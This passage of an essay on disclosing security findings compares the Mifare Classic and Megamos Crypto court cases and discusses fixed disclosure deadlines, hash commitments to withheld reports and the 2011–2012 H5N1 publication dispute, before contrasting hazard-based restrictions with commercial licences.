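Five years earlier, a Dutch court had refused a similar request about the Mifare Classic, a chip in travel cards and building passes. Researchers at Radboud University, where Verdult and Ege later worked on Megamos, had broken the chip's security. *Why Being Open about Security Makes Us All Safer* (Schneier, 2008) called its design "kindergarten cryptography" and reported that the group demonstrated the attack by riding the London Underground for free.

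| | Mifare Classic | Megamos Crypto |
|---|---|---|
| First company told | NXP, the chip's maker, March 2008 | EM, the chip's maker, November 2012 |
| Planned publication | October 2008, after seven months | August 2013, after nine months |
| Who sued | NXP | Volkswagen, with Thales added |
| Ruling | Publication allowed, July 2008 | Cipher barred from publication, June 2013 |
| Actual publication | On schedule | August 2015, without one sentence |

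The Radboud team gave less notice than the Megamos team, yet the Dutch judge found that it had acted with due care. In the English case, Mr Justice Birss described the Megamos team's appeal to responsible disclosure as "self-justification". One difference is that the Radboud team had told NXP, the company that later sued, and Radboud University (2008) says it also sent NXP the paper in June. Volkswagen could fairly complain that nobody had told it sooner, though Mr Justice Birss accepted that this was not the researchers' fault.

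Both courts applied the right to free expression in the European Convention on Human Rights. EDRi's *University researcher may publish their findings on NXP Mifare chip* reports that the Dutch court required convincing proof of a "pressing social need" for a ban. The court also held that any damage to NXP would come from making a defective chip, not from the article describing it. That is a good answer to NXP's complaint about its own losses, but a weaker one to the concerns of a customer whose building had Mifare locks. NXP said that some customers would need years to change their systems, but the court gave more weight to the fact that people who know about a weakness can take precautions.

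NXP's director told a news agency that the company had lacked time for extra security measures, according to DutchNews.nl's *Researchers can publish NXP chip exposé* (2008). The university had offered to let an arbitrator decide the publication date, which a company that only needed more time might have been expected to accept, but Computable reports that NXP refused.

*MIFARE Classic* (Teuwen, 2024) still described the cards as widely used and vulnerable, years after their flaws were published. Customers who bought them after 2008 could at least have known about the flaws.

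A company can discourage research without winning in court. In *Under Pressure*, a pilot survey of security researchers and journalists, Doe and Whittaker (2026) found that half of respondents had received at least one legal threat over their work. The true share could be lower, because people who have been threatened may be more likely to respond. Park and Thomas (2026) interviewed 36 researchers in Britain and the United States who had experienced legal risk, and concluded in *Above the Parapets* that broad anti-hacking laws deter good-faith research.

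### Coordinated disclosure with a fixed date

Security researchers try to avoid such disputes through coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw privately sends the product's owner a report detailed enough to reproduce it, along with a publication date. The owner confirms the flaw, warns other companies that depend on the same component, and prepares a fix. The researcher publishes once users have had a chance to install the fix, or on the set date if there is no fix by then.

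Carolina and Paterson thought the English judge had missed the importance of the publication date. He described responsible disclosure, the older name for the practice, as telling the manufacturer before publishing. They replied that the person who finds the flaw also sets a publication date at the start and keeps to it. They said the wait is usually six weeks for software and six months for hardware, and longer in extreme cases.

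Without a fixed publication date, an owner can save money by leaving a flaw unfixed, as long as nobody else finds it, but the risk to users keeps growing. Suppose criminals have a 5% chance each month of discovering a flaw themselves (an invented figure). They would have about a 37% chance of finding it within the nine months the Megamos team planned to wait, and about an 82% chance over the 33 months that passed between the first report and publication. Swiss Post's 2019 rule restarted a 45-day silence after every exchange, so it had the same weakness as setting no date.

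Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has some of the best-known disclosure deadlines. Under the policy it set out in July 2025, the software's owner has 90 days to fix a flaw. If the owner meets that deadline, Project Zero waits 30 days after the fix before publishing the technical details, so that users can update. Otherwise, Project Zero normally publishes on day 90, though it can allow two more weeks for a fix that is nearly ready. When attackers are already using the flaw, the owner has seven days to fix it.

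In the same policy, Project Zero began a trial of announcing, within about a week of each report, which product is affected and when the deadline expires. The announcement leaves out anything that would help an attacker. It is meant partly for companies that build on other companies' components, since they often learn of a flaw late or not at all. Such a notice about the Megamos chip in November 2012 could have alerted Volkswagen six months earlier. Customers also learn from the announcement that a finding exists, so they can ask about it if the details never appear.

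A fixed publication date is a problem when a flaw can't be fixed in time. Nobody can replace the chips in millions of car keys within 90 days, and the researchers who broke the TETRA radio ciphers waited about a year and a half because those flaws also took longer to fix. In such cases, the finder and the owner could agree on a longer limit at the start, such as 18 months, and let an arbitrator decide any request for more time.

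### How to prove that a withheld report exists

While the Megamos researchers could not publish their paper, they used a hash commitment to show that it already existed. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single comma gives a completely different one, and nobody can work back from the hash to the text. In a one-page notice with the same title as the paper, Verdult, Garcia and Ege explained that they were under an injunction and printed the hash of the final 2013 version.

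Once the author releases the file, a reader can check the commitment by running the file through the same function and comparing the two fingerprints. The Megamos notice used SHA-512, which produces 512-bit fingerprints. No computer could make the about 2^512 attempts an author would need to find a different text that matched, or the about 2^256 needed to prepare two matching texts in advance and choose between them later.

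The published paper cannot match the fingerprint because it lacks a sentence from the original. It also cites a web page that the researchers consulted in December 2014, more than a year after they created the fingerprint. Readers would need the original file to check the fingerprint, and the agreement with Volkswagen presumably prevents the researchers from releasing it. If they had published a separate fingerprint for each paragraph, removing one sentence would have affected only one of them.

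If a withheld passage is so short that it has only a million plausible versions, a computer can try them all in moments and find the one that matches the fingerprint. The author should therefore add a long random string to each passage before computing its fingerprint, and reveal the string along with the text.

A commitment proves that a particular text existed by the time its fingerprint became public, provided the author posted the fingerprint somewhere they could not backdate it. It does not show that the text is true, since the Megamos fingerprint would have looked just as convincing if the paper had been nonsense. An author can also commit to ten contradictory predictions and reveal only the one that comes true, so readers need to know how many commitments the author made.

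The method suits AI laboratories whose models find flaws in other people's software. A laboratory that announces hundreds of flaws can't describe them until the software's owners have fixed them, but it could publish a fingerprint of each report immediately. When it later released the reports, outsiders could use the fingerprints to confirm that it hadn't rewritten them. Until then, outsiders couldn't tell real flaws from false alarms, so the laboratory would also need the owners or an independent evaluator to confirm a sample.

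Benchmark makers could also use commitments. If MLCommons published a fingerprint of its secret prompts now and the prompts after retiring them, reviewers could check that it had not removed any embarrassing ones. They would still have to trust that MLCommons had sent those same prompts to the chatbots.

### The H5N1 influenza papers

Coordinated disclosure assumes that somebody can eventually fix the problem. That was not the case for two papers submitted in 2011 on H5N1 bird flu. The virus had by then killed more than half of the roughly 600 people with confirmed infections, but it did not spread easily between people. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each reported that an altered form of the virus could spread through the air between mammals. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka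 submitted his to *Nature*.

The US National Institutes of Health had funded both groups, and the government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review the papers. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Its members, who later said they had been unanimous, feared that a hostile group or a careless laboratory could cause a pandemic. The board could only advise, so the decision remained with the authors and the journals.

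The missing details were also useful for public health, since they might help scientists who monitor flu outbreaks recognise a dangerous virus early and help others test vaccines. The board therefore wanted the government to give the full papers to selected scientists. Bruce Alberts, who was now the editor of *Science* and had once welcomed its deal with Celera, said the journal's response would depend heavily on a written, transparent plan for reaching every responsible scientist who needed the information.

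Nobody produced a workable plan in time. Somebody would have had to decide who qualified, including in the poorer countries where H5N1 was circulating, and make sure those people kept the papers secure. US export rules made this harder. They generally exempt openly published research, but details deliberately kept out of a publication could lose the exemption and need a licence to leave the country. Freedom of information requests might have forced the government to release its own copies. The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before he sent his revised paper to *Science*.

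The details also might not have stayed secret for long if the list of recipients had been long enough to serve public health around the world. If each recipient had a 1% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18% with 20 recipients and about 63% with 100.

At a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, 22 people, mostly influenza specialists, concluded that publishing the full papers later would be better than publishing parts of them immediately. They doubted that anyone could quickly set up a system for sharing the withheld parts. Countries that supplied virus samples for research also expected to see the results, and might have stopped sending samples if a US committee could withhold those results.

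The board met again in late March to review revised versions of both papers. This time it voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's in full, and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. It said that the revised papers did not appear to contain information that would immediately enable misuse, and that new evidence had strengthened the case for using the findings in surveillance. The government had also just announced a policy for identifying such research earlier. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

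Michael Osterholm, a board member who had opposed publishing Fouchier's paper, complained that the organisers had arranged the March meeting to favour publication. The board had first compared full publication with controlled sharing, but by March controlled sharing was no longer realistic, so the reversal doesn't prove that the first recommendation was wrong. If the government had already had a list of vetted laboratories and a legal way to send them papers, some members might have voted differently. An AI developer that may one day need to withhold a dangerous finding could learn from this and choose its reviewers beforehand.

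### How these restrictions differ from a commercial licence

Volkswagen had to persuade a judge that publishing the cipher would cause harm. It may also have wanted to avoid embarrassment, but the judge said he would not grant an injunction for that reason alone. The US board had to explain its advice to scientists who disagreed with it. A developer who charges companies to use a safety classifier, however, does not have to justify the charge to anyone.

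The restrictions also applied to different people. The Megamos order covered the researchers, their universities and anyone who helped them publish, whether or not they hoped to make money. Excluding vaccine companies from the H5N1 plan would have made little sense, but AlphaFold 3's terms exclude drug companies, even those that would handle the model carefully.

A hazard restriction should also end when the hazard does, or when secrecy no longer reduces it. Project Zero builds this into its deadlines. The Megamos order was worse in this respect because it lasted "until further notice" and the researchers had to negotiate an end to it. A commercial licence can last as long as it makes money, unless the owner has promised otherwise, as Fair Source developers do.

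Outsiders can test a developer's stated reason for withholding details by checking whether it releases them once that reason no longer applies. If a company withholds a set of jailbreaks because they still work against its chatbot, it should be willing to release them once they stop working on that chatbot and similar models. If it then offers them only to paying customers, it is probably protecting revenue.
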